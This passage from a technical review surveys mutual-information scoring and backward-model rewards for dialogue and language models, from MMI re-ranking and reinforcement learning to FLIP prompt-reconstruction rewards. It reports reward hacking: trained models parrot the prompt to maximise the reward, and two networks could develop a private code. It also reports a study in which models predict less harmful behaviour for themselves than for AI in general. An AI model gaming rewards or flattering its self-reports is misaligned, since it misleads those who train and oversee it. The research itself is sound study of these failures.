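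Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, state this relationship in a formula. They consider an ideal system that raises the backward score as far as possible while staying within a set distance of the forward model. It gives replies with a probability proportional to

p(T|S) × p(S|T)^α

where α is larger if the system may move further from the forward model. Taking the logarithm gives the MMI-bidi score up to a constant factor, with α = λ/(1 − λ). If the system instead raises the forward score, the result is p(T|S)^(1+α), which is the same as sampling at a lower temperature. It only makes likely replies likelier. Picking the best of several samples approximates these ideal systems.

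Their experiment also compares forward and backward scores on the same kind of candidate list, which the DialoGPT results do not. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of 805 questions and instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether the chosen answer was better than one of its own. The win rates correct for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| How the system chose the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
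| One answer, no choice | 24.38% |
| Highest p(T\|S), according to Gemini itself | 27.05% |
| Highest p(T\|S), according to a separate model | 24.27% |
| Highest p(S\|T), according to an ordinary model with a suitable prompt | 29.19% |
| Highest p(S\|T), according to a model trained on reversed text | 32.44% |

The separate forward scorer and the ordinary backward scorer both learned from text in the normal order, but the backward scorer did about five points better. This is good evidence that the direction of scoring matters and that the gain doesn't come merely from choosing among 16 answers. Training on reversed text added another three points. However, GPT-4 was both the judge and the opponent, and Yerram and colleagues tested mainly short questions with long answers. They leave open whether the advantage extends to other tasks.

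Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, applied the weighted MMI-bidi score to mathematics problems. Their backward model predicts text from the last word to the first, and they trained it further on mathematical reasoning before using it to choose among 64 solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems that two specialised models solved.

| | QwenMath, MATH-500 | QwenMath, AIME 2024 | DeepSeekMath, MATH-500 | DeepSeekMath, AIME 2024 |
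|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 78.0 | 16.7 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| Random choice from 64 | 73.9 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 9.0 |
| Re-ranked choice from 64 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 43.6 | 13.3 |

On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the method solved two more problems than greedy decoding with QwenMath and one more with DeepSeekMath. Yin and colleagues didn't compare the method with choosing the most probable solution or the most common final answer, so the results don't show how much the backward term contributed.

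In one example, the forward model's most probable solution to a word problem did not account for a download having to restart. The backward model could not reconstruct the full problem from that solution and gave it a low score. The score can catch an omission like this, but a solution that uses every fact and contains an arithmetic mistake may still predict the problem well.

Scoring solutions step by step had mixed results. For OpenMath2, a third model, it did slightly better than re-ranking finished solutions on three of the four tests. On the fourth, AIME, it solved 6.7% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for greedy decoding and 16.7% for re-ranking. Yin and colleagues suggest that the search discarded partly correct solutions too early.

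### A case without improvement

In Khayrallah and Sedoc's tests on DailyDialog, re-ranking reduced the quality and variety of replies from both an ordinary model and one trained on automatic paraphrases of the recorded replies, a method they call SMRT. METEOR and ROUGE-L measure overlap with several human replies per context.

| | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 12.8 | 34.0 | 11.6% |
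| Ordinary model, re-ranked | 12.7 | 33.5 | 10.1% |
| SMRT model | 13.8 | 36.1 | 17.4% |
| SMRT model, re-ranked | 13.7 | 35.8 | 15.7% |

The loss of quality may be too small for people to notice. Khayrallah and Sedoc had judges compare the two re-ranked systems with each other, but not with the versions that had no re-ranking. The loss of variety is larger. Khayrallah and Sedoc don't explain it, but their set-up differed from the successful ones in several ways.

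Khayrallah and Sedoc gave the backward score a weight of only 0.1, whereas Li and colleagues' tuning weighted the two models about equally and DialoGPT used the backward score alone. Khayrallah and Sedoc chose their weight using measures that reward overlap with everyday human replies. Many of those replies are fairly generic, so the measures gave little reason to choose a higher weight.

The amount of data may also matter. DailyDialog has about 80,000 turns, compared with 23 million exchanges in the Twitter experiment, and a backward model trained on so few conversations may be poor at identifying which context a reply belongs to. The forward model's candidate lists probably also contained many generic replies, since a similar baseline in Khayrallah and Sedoc's work on Grice's maxims usually scored "I don't know." above the real reply.

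A wider search is probably another cause of the fall in variety. Khayrallah and Sedoc normally used a beam of 10, but a list of 100 candidates ordinarily requires a beam of at least 100. A wider beam tends to find more generic replies, as it did on Twitter, and re-ranking would mostly keep the replies that beam put first, because likelihood has nine tenths of the weight. The paper doesn't report how varied the top replies from the lists of 100 were without the backward model, which would show whether the wider beam caused the drop.

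## Training a dialogue model on the backward score

Re-ranking leaves the dialogue model unchanged, so the model still gives "I don't know" the same high probability. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives this as one reason the 2015 method did not fully eliminate bland replies. A model that learns from the backward score during training could generate specific replies without re-ranking.

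Ordinary training can't use the score, because it only raises the probability of recorded replies. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning lets the model sample its own reply T and gives that reply a numerical reward, r. Training then adjusts the network in the direction

[r − b] × ∇ log p(T|S)

where ∇ log p(T|S) is the change that makes T more probable. The baseline b is usually an average reward, so replies that score above average become more probable and the others less.

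Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the backward probability, and the model answers "How old are you?" once with "I don't know" and once with "Twenty-five". With the probabilities from the earlier example, the rewards are −6.68 and −3.22, and their average is −4.95. Training pushes "Twenty-five" up with a weight of 1.73 and "I don't know" down with the same weight. Without the baseline, both weights would be negative, and each update would push down whatever the model had just written. (The baseline cancels out over many samples, as Li shows in *Teaching Machines to Converse*, but it makes the updates less erratic.)

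### Three rewards and simulated conversations

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two copies of the 2015 re-ranking system talk to each other and found that the conversations soon stalled. In one, the copies repeatedly said "See you later" to each other. In another, one copy kept answering "I don't know what you are talking about", and the other kept accusing it of not understanding its own words. A score for a single reply doesn't measure whether the reply leaves the other speaker with anything to say, so Li and colleagues rewarded each turn for three properties.

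The reward for ease of answering is high when the turn T is unlikely to get a dull answer:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/N_d) log p(d|T)

The sum runs over a hand-written list of eight dull replies d, such as "I have no idea", and N_d is the number of words in d. The probability comes from an ordinary dialogue model. The list can't cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues expected the model to treat similar phrases similarly.

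The reward for information flow penalises a speaker who repeats himself:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the encoder's lists of numbers for two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, which gives a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. (The formula has no value if the cosine is zero or negative, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled that case.)

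The reward for semantic coherence is the mutual-information term:

r₃ = (1/N_T) log p(T|S) + (1/N_q) log p(q|T)

S is the previous two turns, q is the later of them, and N_T and N_q are the numbers of words in T and q. This is the MMI-bidi score with equal weights, but averaged per word. It is meant to stop the model from getting the other two rewards with ungrammatical or unrelated text. The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃.

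Training had three stages. Li and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles. They then used policy gradients to train it on the mutual-information score alone, because an ordinary model would have sampled mostly dull replies and learned little from them. In the last stage, two copies of the model talked to each other, and each turn got credit for the rewards of the whole conversation, including those from later turns. These conversations started from 800,000 messages that were unlikely to provoke "I don't know what you are talking about". The researchers lengthened the conversations from two turns to at most five, because with five candidates per turn, a five-turn conversation can already go 3,125 ways.

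In the test, the copies talked for fewer than eight turns, stopping early if one gave a dull reply or largely repeated its previous turn.

| | Turns before stalling | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Three rewards | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The number of turns is weak evidence of better conversation. The rule for ending a conversation uses a list of eight dull phrases and a check for repetition, and r₁ and r₂ penalise nearly the same things, so longer conversations mainly show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The human judgements are better evidence. Three judges compared each pair of outputs from the new system and the mutual-information system.

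| | New system better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single reply, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversation, overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The large gain appears only over several turns. When asked "How old are you?", the mutual-information system answered "I'm 16." and the new one answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The new system often ends a turn with a question, which keeps a conversation going without making the reply much better. Li and colleagues didn't test the three rewards separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much the mutual-information term contributed.

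Training also exposed gaps in the rewards. In one conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age, and both always answered that their name was Daniel and they were twelve. The repetition penalty didn't catch this because it compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, which were always different. Li and colleagues concluded that hand-written rewards can't cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

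*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018) describes a later self-play system in which rewards train only the choice of what type of turn to make next. The network that writes the replies stays fixed, partly to save time and partly to stop the replies from drifting away from human language.

### Adversarial Information Maximization

Zhang and colleagues trained on the backward score within single exchanges, in a method they call Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM). They derive the reward from mutual information itself. The mutual information between the contexts and the system's own replies is

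I(S; T) = H(S) + average of log p(S|T)

where p(S|T) is the true probability that the system was answering S when it wrote T. Calculating this exactly would require the system's probability of writing T in answer to every possible context. A backward model q provides an estimate instead. Adding and subtracting log q(S|T) gives

I(S; T) = H(S) + average of log q(S|T) + average of log [p(S|T) / q(S|T)]

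The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the estimate is from the truth. It is never below zero, because no estimate can predict the contexts better on average than the true probabilities do. Leaving it out therefore gives the lower bound mentioned earlier:

I(S; T) ≥ H(S) + average of log q(S|T)

The model can't change H(S), so training uses log q(S|T) as the reward.

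The bound is tighter when the backward model is more accurate. The earlier chatbot receives four equally common messages and has one fixed reply for each, so its mutual information is 2 bits. If the backward model gives the right message a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.9, or 1.85 bits. At a probability of 0.25, which is pure guessing, the bound is 0. At 0.1 it is −1.32, which is still true but useless because mutual information is never negative.

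Zhang and colleagues therefore keep training the backward model on the chatbot's replies, which tightens the bound. But a backward model trained this way could learn to decode even the serial numbers in the earlier example. The two networks could then develop a private code with very high mutual information and no meaning for the user.

The adversarial part of the method works against this, although Zhang and colleagues introduce it to increase diversity. It is a generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human replies from generated ones while the dialogue model learns to fool it. This discriminator turns the context and a reply into lists of numbers and measures their cosine similarity, D(S, T). Training the discriminator widens the gap between the human reply's similarity and the generated reply's. The dialogue model tries to maximise

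−f(D(S, human reply) − D(S, T)) + λ log q(S|T)

where f is an increasing function and λ is 0.1. Constant generic replies are easy to recognise as artificial because human replies vary more, and so are serial numbers.

The backward model can also be bland, so a dual version, DAIM, trains it with the same kind of adversarial and backward rewards as the forward model. The table shows results on 2,000 Reddit contexts after training on about 1.6 million exchanges. It also includes a version with only the adversarial part, and MMI-bidi with a beam of 200.

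| | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.040 | 0.153 |
| MMI-bidi | 1.87 | 0.046 | 0.127 |
| Adversarial part only | 1.83 | 0.052 | 0.199 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.205 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| Human replies | – | 0.129 | 0.616 |

Most of the extra variety came from the adversarial part, and adding the backward reward mainly raised BLEU. This was clearer on Twitter, where the backward reward raised BLEU from 0.62 to 0.85 but lowered distinct-2 from 0.102 to 0.092. This fits the earlier argument that the backward score rewards relevance more directly than variety. DAIM had the highest distinct-2 on both datasets and took 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary model.

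In the human evaluation, seven judges compared pairs of replies to 600 contexts. The first figure in each pair is DAIM's.

| DAIM compared with | Informativeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 53.2% to 46.8% | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| MMI-bidi | 51.6% to 48.4% | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| Human replies | 38.5% to 61.5% | 40.0% to 60.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that DAIM's advantage over MMI-bidi in informativeness is statistically significant (p < 0.00001). If the figures are shares of 4,200 independent choices, though, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 26. They may instead be averages of more finely graded scores. Either way, the gain over re-ranking is small. In one sample context, a speaker with missing socks asks whether the other person has those as well. DAIM's reply is "Check your pants", while MMI-bidi's combines a specific part with a generic one, "I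 don't have socks, but I have no idea what you're talking about".

### Parroting

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried training DialoGPT with policy gradients on a similar reward, the backward probability p(S|T). The reward on held-out conversations rose steadily, but the model learned simply to repeat the context, which they call parroting, so they used re-ranking instead.

The formula shows why this happens. For a given context, training maximises the average reward

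J = Σ p(T|S) × p(S|T)

where the sum runs over all possible replies, the model can change p(T|S), and the backward model is fixed. An average can't exceed its largest value, so J is highest when the model puts all its probability on the one reply with the highest p(S|T). The formula contains nothing about how probable that reply was before training, or whether a person would ever write it.

A copy of the context is about the best reply by this standard, because it contains every word that the backward model has to predict. If each reply is an exact copy, the reply fully determines the context, so mutual information reaches its maximum, H(S). Other ways of encoding the context in the reply could reach the same value, but a backward model trained on conversations can learn to recognise copying, because real replies often repeat words from the message. Training can also reach complete copying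 gradually, since repeating a few words already raises the reward.

Copying also causes trouble for systems that match contexts with replies. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017), in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, trained a network on 79 million tweet-reply pairs to score how well a reply fits a context. When the network ranked about a thousand candidates, including the context itself, the context's average position was 0.9, where 0 is first place. Using contexts as examples of wrong replies during training moved the context down to an average position of 19.4 and improved the ranking of real replies. Even then, the context usually scored higher than the real reply.

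Zhang, Sun and colleagues hadn't seen parroting with the older recurrent networks, and they suspect that transformers, the type of network DialoGPT uses, are prone to it because they are more powerful. This is plausible, since AIM's forward model had to compress the whole context into 100 numbers, which makes exact copying hard, whereas a transformer has access to every word. But the difference could also come from training. AIM used a discriminator and a small amount of ordinary likelihood training to keep its output close to human language, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues mention neither in their own attempt. No experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

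The age example shows how copying the question becomes more likely as training moves further from the original model. Suppose the original model answers "How old are you?" with the same question one time in 10,000, and the backward model gives the question a probability of 0.9 after such a copy. The original model gives the forty ages a combined probability of 0.80, and the backward model gives the question a probability of 0.04 after each age. The formula of Yerram and colleagues weights each reply by p(T|S) × p(S|T)^α, where a larger α allows more movement from the original model. Considering only the copy and the ages, the formula gives the following shares.

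| α | One of the forty ages | Copy of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% |
| 4 | 3% | 97% |

A moderate amount of the reward nearly eliminates "I don't know" without causing much copying. Training without limit corresponds to continually increasing α, so the model ends up copying its input.

Re-ranking a fixed list limits copying just as it limits garbled replies. If a reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is at most 16 in 10,000. Choosing among N samples can therefore multiply a reply's probability by at most N, however high its backward score.

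The same limit can be stated more generally as a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the upper bound log N − 1 + 1/N, which is 1.84 nats for 16 samples. A system that always copied would have a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and re-ranking would need about 27,000 samples to reach that. The actual divergence can be much smaller than the bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it stays below 0.69 nats however many samples the system draws.

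Training can impose a similar limit by penalising divergence from the original model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used such a penalty while rewarding mutual information between a model's written reasoning and its answer, and the reasoning did not become a copy of the answer. Methods that learn from pairs of better and worse replies can also avoid rewarding mutual information for its own sake. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) warns that maximising average PMI would encourage dependence on the context regardless of quality, and instead widens the gap in PMI between the better reply and the worse one. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses PMI only to adjust the settings of such training. Copying the prompt is also an obvious way to exploit newer rewards based on reconstructing the prompt from the answer, such as the one in *Small Reward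 Models via Backward Inference* (2026).

### Inverse adversarial training

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, found a milder form of parroting when the backward score was used only to re-rank replies, not for training. Asked "What have you done with him in the bar last night?", an ordinary model answered "Nothing at all." Re-ranking with a backward model instead chose "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night," which is longer and less natural but adds no information.

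Their alternative, inverse adversarial training, needs no backward model. It damages the conversation history and checks whether the reply becomes less probable. The damage can be to whole turns, by shuffling, reversing, dropping or replacing them, or by keeping only the latest few. It can also be to the words within turns, for example by deleting all the nouns or replacing 30% of the words at random. (Conventional adversarial training does the opposite, teaching a model to give the same output when its input changes slightly.)

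With S′ for the damaged history, the reward for a reply is

R = log p(T|S) − log p(T|S′)

This reward resembles PMI, but it uses the reply's probability after a damaged history instead of its probability without any history. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.05 after "How old are you?" and 0.045 after a damaged version of the question, its reward is 0.11. "Twenty-five" gets a reward of 3.69 if its probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0005.

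A separate penalty applies to what the model does with the damaged history:

P = min(0, R − M)

M is a margin. If it is 1, "Twenty-five" gets no penalty, while "I don't know" gets −0.89, and training makes it less probable after the damaged history. The two parts add up to the update

R × ∇ log p(T|S) + P × ∇ log p(T|S′)

In Zhou and colleagues' method, T alternates between a recorded reply and one generated by the model. They also considered lowering the probability of every recorded reply after a damaged history. They rejected this because the damage often barely changes a model's output, so training would raise and lower the probability of the same reply for almost the same input. This approach would also treat dull and specific replies alike.

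The table shows results on DailyDialog. For the ratings, 20 graduate students chatted with the systems and scored them from 1 to 5. They judged diversity by how much specific information the replies gave.

| | Distinct-2 | Overlap with last message | Fluency | Consistency | Diversity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.28% | 15.6% | 2.83 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| MMI-antiLM | 11.27% | 26.7% | 2.73 | 2.78 | 3.10 |
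| MMI-bidi | 9.29% | 31.5% | 2.80 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| Inverse adversarial training | 9.81% | 15.4% | 3.02 | 3.05 | 3.34 |

Both forms of MMI raised distinct-2 a lot, but the students noticed barely any increase in variety. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to replies that repeat words from the messages. Because the messages vary, the copied word pairs vary too, so distinct-n rises even though the replies add nothing. Inverse adversarial training left the overlap between messages and replies almost unchanged and got the best ratings, although the gains were only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

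The trained model also relied more on the history. Damaging the history raised the perplexity of the recorded replies, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, by 3.69 on DailyDialog and 2.37 on film subtitles, compared with 2.71 and 1.94 for the ordinary model. The method trains for this sensitivity directly, so the result confirms that training worked but doesn't show that the conversations improved. One sample suggests the method can help. After a question about how long the drive to London would take, followed by a remark about a company car, MMI-bidi answered "I haven't seen your company car, have you?" The new model returned to the earlier question with "No, I don't think we can arrive on time."

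Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the reward lowered the diversity rating from 3.36 to 3.12, and removing the penalty lowered the consistency rating from 3.02 to 2.82. Training only on replies that the model wrote itself lowered the fluency rating from 2.86 to 2.68.

The reward alone doesn't prevent parroting. If the model copies the last message, the copy's probability should fall sharply when that message changes, and a sharp fall earns a high reward. The recorded replies probably keep the model from exploiting this, since people rarely answer by repeating what they have just heard. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the version without recorded replies copied.

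## Generic answers and prompt-reconstruction rewards in large language models

The dialogue models covered so far learned mainly to predict recorded replies. Later assistants are trained further to produce the kind of answers that people or other models prefer in comparisons. People usually complain that these assistants keep giving the same answer to a given prompt, and less often that they give an answer that would fit any prompt.

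The conditional entropy H(T|S) is low when a model keeps giving the same answer to a particular prompt, and the entropy H(T) is low when it gives the same answer to every prompt. Maximising mutual information, H(T) − H(T|S), discourages only a low H(T).

### Sameness across prompts and within one prompt

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They selected 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, using random sampling. An embedding model converted each answer into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measured how similar the answers were. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

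Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The same data also provide evidence about how similar answers to different prompts are. Jiang and colleagues found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers, though they used these only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on answers from 43 of the models and found a median of about 0.11 for different prompts. Pairs from the same model scored 0.111 and pairs from different models 0.109, so a model's answers to different prompts are barely more alike than answers from different models. A chatbot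 that answered everything with "I don't know" would score 1. By this measure, the 2015 form of the problem has largely disappeared for open-ended prompts.

However, embeddings depend heavily on topic. An answer that names the topic and adds stock phrases will have a different embedding from an answer on another topic, even if both follow the same template. The "Empower Your Journey" motto would suit thousands of self-help pages, but its embedding is still far from that of a phone case description. The low similarity rules out a single answer to every prompt, but it doesn't show that answers are specific to a prompt's details.

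Similarity between answers to the same prompt is better documented, though Schaeffer and colleagues dispute its size. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they look more alike than answers to different prompts. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. The fairer baseline therefore still shows some excess similarity, but much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

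Counting ideas shows the repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. In the 43-model data, the share was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so answers on a typical topic vary more. Neither study compares the models with people, who have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

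Mutual-information scoring wouldn't remove "Time is a river", because the phrase is rare in general but very common after this prompt, which gives it a high PMI. Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that could be classified, and the most effective rewordings reduced this to 34% or 35%. One of these told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. But the effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that fit no single idea roughly doubled.

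### Raters' preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the sameness in models' answers to the people who compare those answers. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model (one without preference training) assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward model that learns their judgements perfectly therefore learns this bias, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a fault in the data, not only in the training algorithm.

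A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the bias adds α log p(T|S) to the reward, where p is the model before preference training. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the trained model gives each one a probability proportional to p(T|S)^(1+α), according to the formula of Yerram and colleagues. In this formula, α also depends on how far training may move the model. If the river metaphor starts at 50% and ten others start at 5% each, the river's share rises to 91% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 2.

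This bias could favour generic answers as well as typical ones, because

log p(T|S) = PMI(S, T) + log p(T)

An answer can be likely because it suits the prompt or because people often say it whatever the prompt. The raters' preference for likely text doesn't show how strongly they respond to each factor, because likelihood combines the two.

Reward models can make answers more alike even where raters have no clear favourite. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each item, totalling 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Scores from reward models and from models acting as judges followed the human ratings much less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will make that answer more common.

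*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this works about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.8% and the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt 77.6%. Most of the gap seems to come from putting the *Verbalized Sampling* request in the system prompt, because the plain request reached only 76.3% when it was also put there.

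*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be less or more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could bring their variety closer to the target in both cases.

### Generic self-descriptions

A language model's answer can fit the question but contain little that is specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are specific to the model. They used nine behavioural tests and twelve model versions from six companies. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

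The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions perfectly track where the behaviour is more common, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI systems in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
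| The other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The last row has an advantage because it averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their errors. In a more direct comparison, each model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

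This isn't because all the models behave alike. Other models' behaviour explains almost all the reliable variation in which subjects are hard for a model, but hardly any of the reliable variation in some tests of whether an AI agent follows company policy. In those policy tests, there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement like "I would not" shouldn't reassure anyone, and that a question about AI systems in general is at least as informative and less flattering.

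The self-predictions weren't completely generic. After accounting for how the other models behaved, the predictions made with the test questions still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This could reflect self-knowledge, or just a good reading of the questions. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, weren't detectably better at describing themselves, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest improvement.

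Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Generic self-descriptions have low mutual information with the identity of the model that wrote them, regardless of their mutual information with the prompt. A backward model that predicts the prompt from the answer wouldn't detect this, since a generic self-description can make the question easy to predict.

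### Rewarding answers that reveal their prompt

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues turn the backward score into a reward that needs no access to a model's probabilities. Their method, FLIP, prompts a language model to infer, from the answer alone, the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

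They measure the overlap with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the inferred instruction that also occur in the real one, and recall is the share of words in the real instruction that also occur in the inferred one. Capitalization, punctuation and articles don't count. In one of their examples, the instruction asks for "the animal that symbolizes the U.S." and the answer is pandas, from which the model infers "the animal that symbolizes China". If these phrases were the whole instructions, three of the four counted words in each would match, and F1 would be 0.75. A correct answer from which the model recovers the exact question would get 1.

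FLIP is closely related to the backward probability. If the model could infer many instructions S′ from the reply T, the average reward would be

Σ p(S′|T) × F1(S, S′)

This sum reduces to p(S|T) if F1 is replaced with an exact comparison, which gives 1 for the same instruction and 0 for any other. F1 also gives partial credit for an instruction that is close but not identical. In practice, FLIP uses a single inferred instruction, on the assumption that a detailed answer leaves little doubt about what the user asked. A reply like "I don't know" leaves a lot of doubt, so it should score badly.

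#### Choosing the best of four answers

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where the evaluator has to pick the preferred answer to an instruction from four options, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. They used 13 small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters and compared FLIP with three ways of using the same models as judges. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the models.

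| | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rates each answer | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Judge picks from all four | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| Judge compares pairs | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

The paper's headline figure, that FLIP beats the judging methods by 79.6%, is an average of relative gains. FLIP's accuracy is 34.5%, and the three judging methods average 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%, so the relative gains are 99.4%, 64.3% and 75.1%. In percentage points, FLIP is 13.5 ahead of the best judging method. All three judging averages are below chance, and dividing by such small numbers makes the gain look larger.

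A judge can do worse than chance because a tie or an unreadable verdict counts as an error. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend this rule by arguing that a system gets no usable reward from such a verdict. They also report accuracy on readable verdicts alone, which is 40.2% for FLIP and 34.3% for the best judging method. Averaging the relative gains in the same way for these verdicts gives about 30% instead of 79.6%.

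Almost all of FLIP's remaining advantage comes from Focus, the subset that tests whether an answer stays on the subject of an ordinary question. Counting only readable verdicts, FLIP scored 61.3% on Focus and the best judging method scored 40.8%. On the other three subsets, FLIP was at most about two points ahead, and on one of them, precise instructions, it was half a point behind. This pattern is expected from a backward score, which rewards relevance but not truth.

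In an example from Focus, the instruction asks for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One answer lists them, while another describes how American public opinion changed after the bombings. The model inferred an instruction about reasons for and against from the first answer and one about public opinion from the second. The F1 scores were low, at 0.341 and 0.318, because both inferred instructions were much longer than the real one and contained many words that it did not. A small difference is enough to rank answers to the same prompt, but the absolute scores mean little.

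FLIP's advantage shrinks as the judge gets better. On Focus, GPT-4.1 was right 73.4% of the time as a judge and 75.0% with FLIP. In models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, comparing pairs scored 36.1% on Math and 32.9% on Factuality, while FLIP scored 26.3% and 27.9%. Specially trained reward models do better still. One with 600 million parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 79.5% on Focus and 71.6% on Math, while FLIP with a general model of the same size scored 65.7% and 26.3%, though the scoring rules differ slightly. FLIP is therefore most useful when a developer has only a small general model and no preference data.

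Counting the words that the answer itself shares with the instruction is simpler than FLIP but doesn't work as a reward. This direct overlap gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, FLIP raised the share of prompts answered correctly from 54.0% to 62.5%, while direct overlap lowered it to 52.3%.

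#### Training with the reward, and copying the prompt

FLIP can also serve as a reward in training. Wang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that had already been trained on preferences. The model wrote eight answers to each of 12,000 real user prompts, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Before this training, the model averaged 62.3 on five tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction-following.

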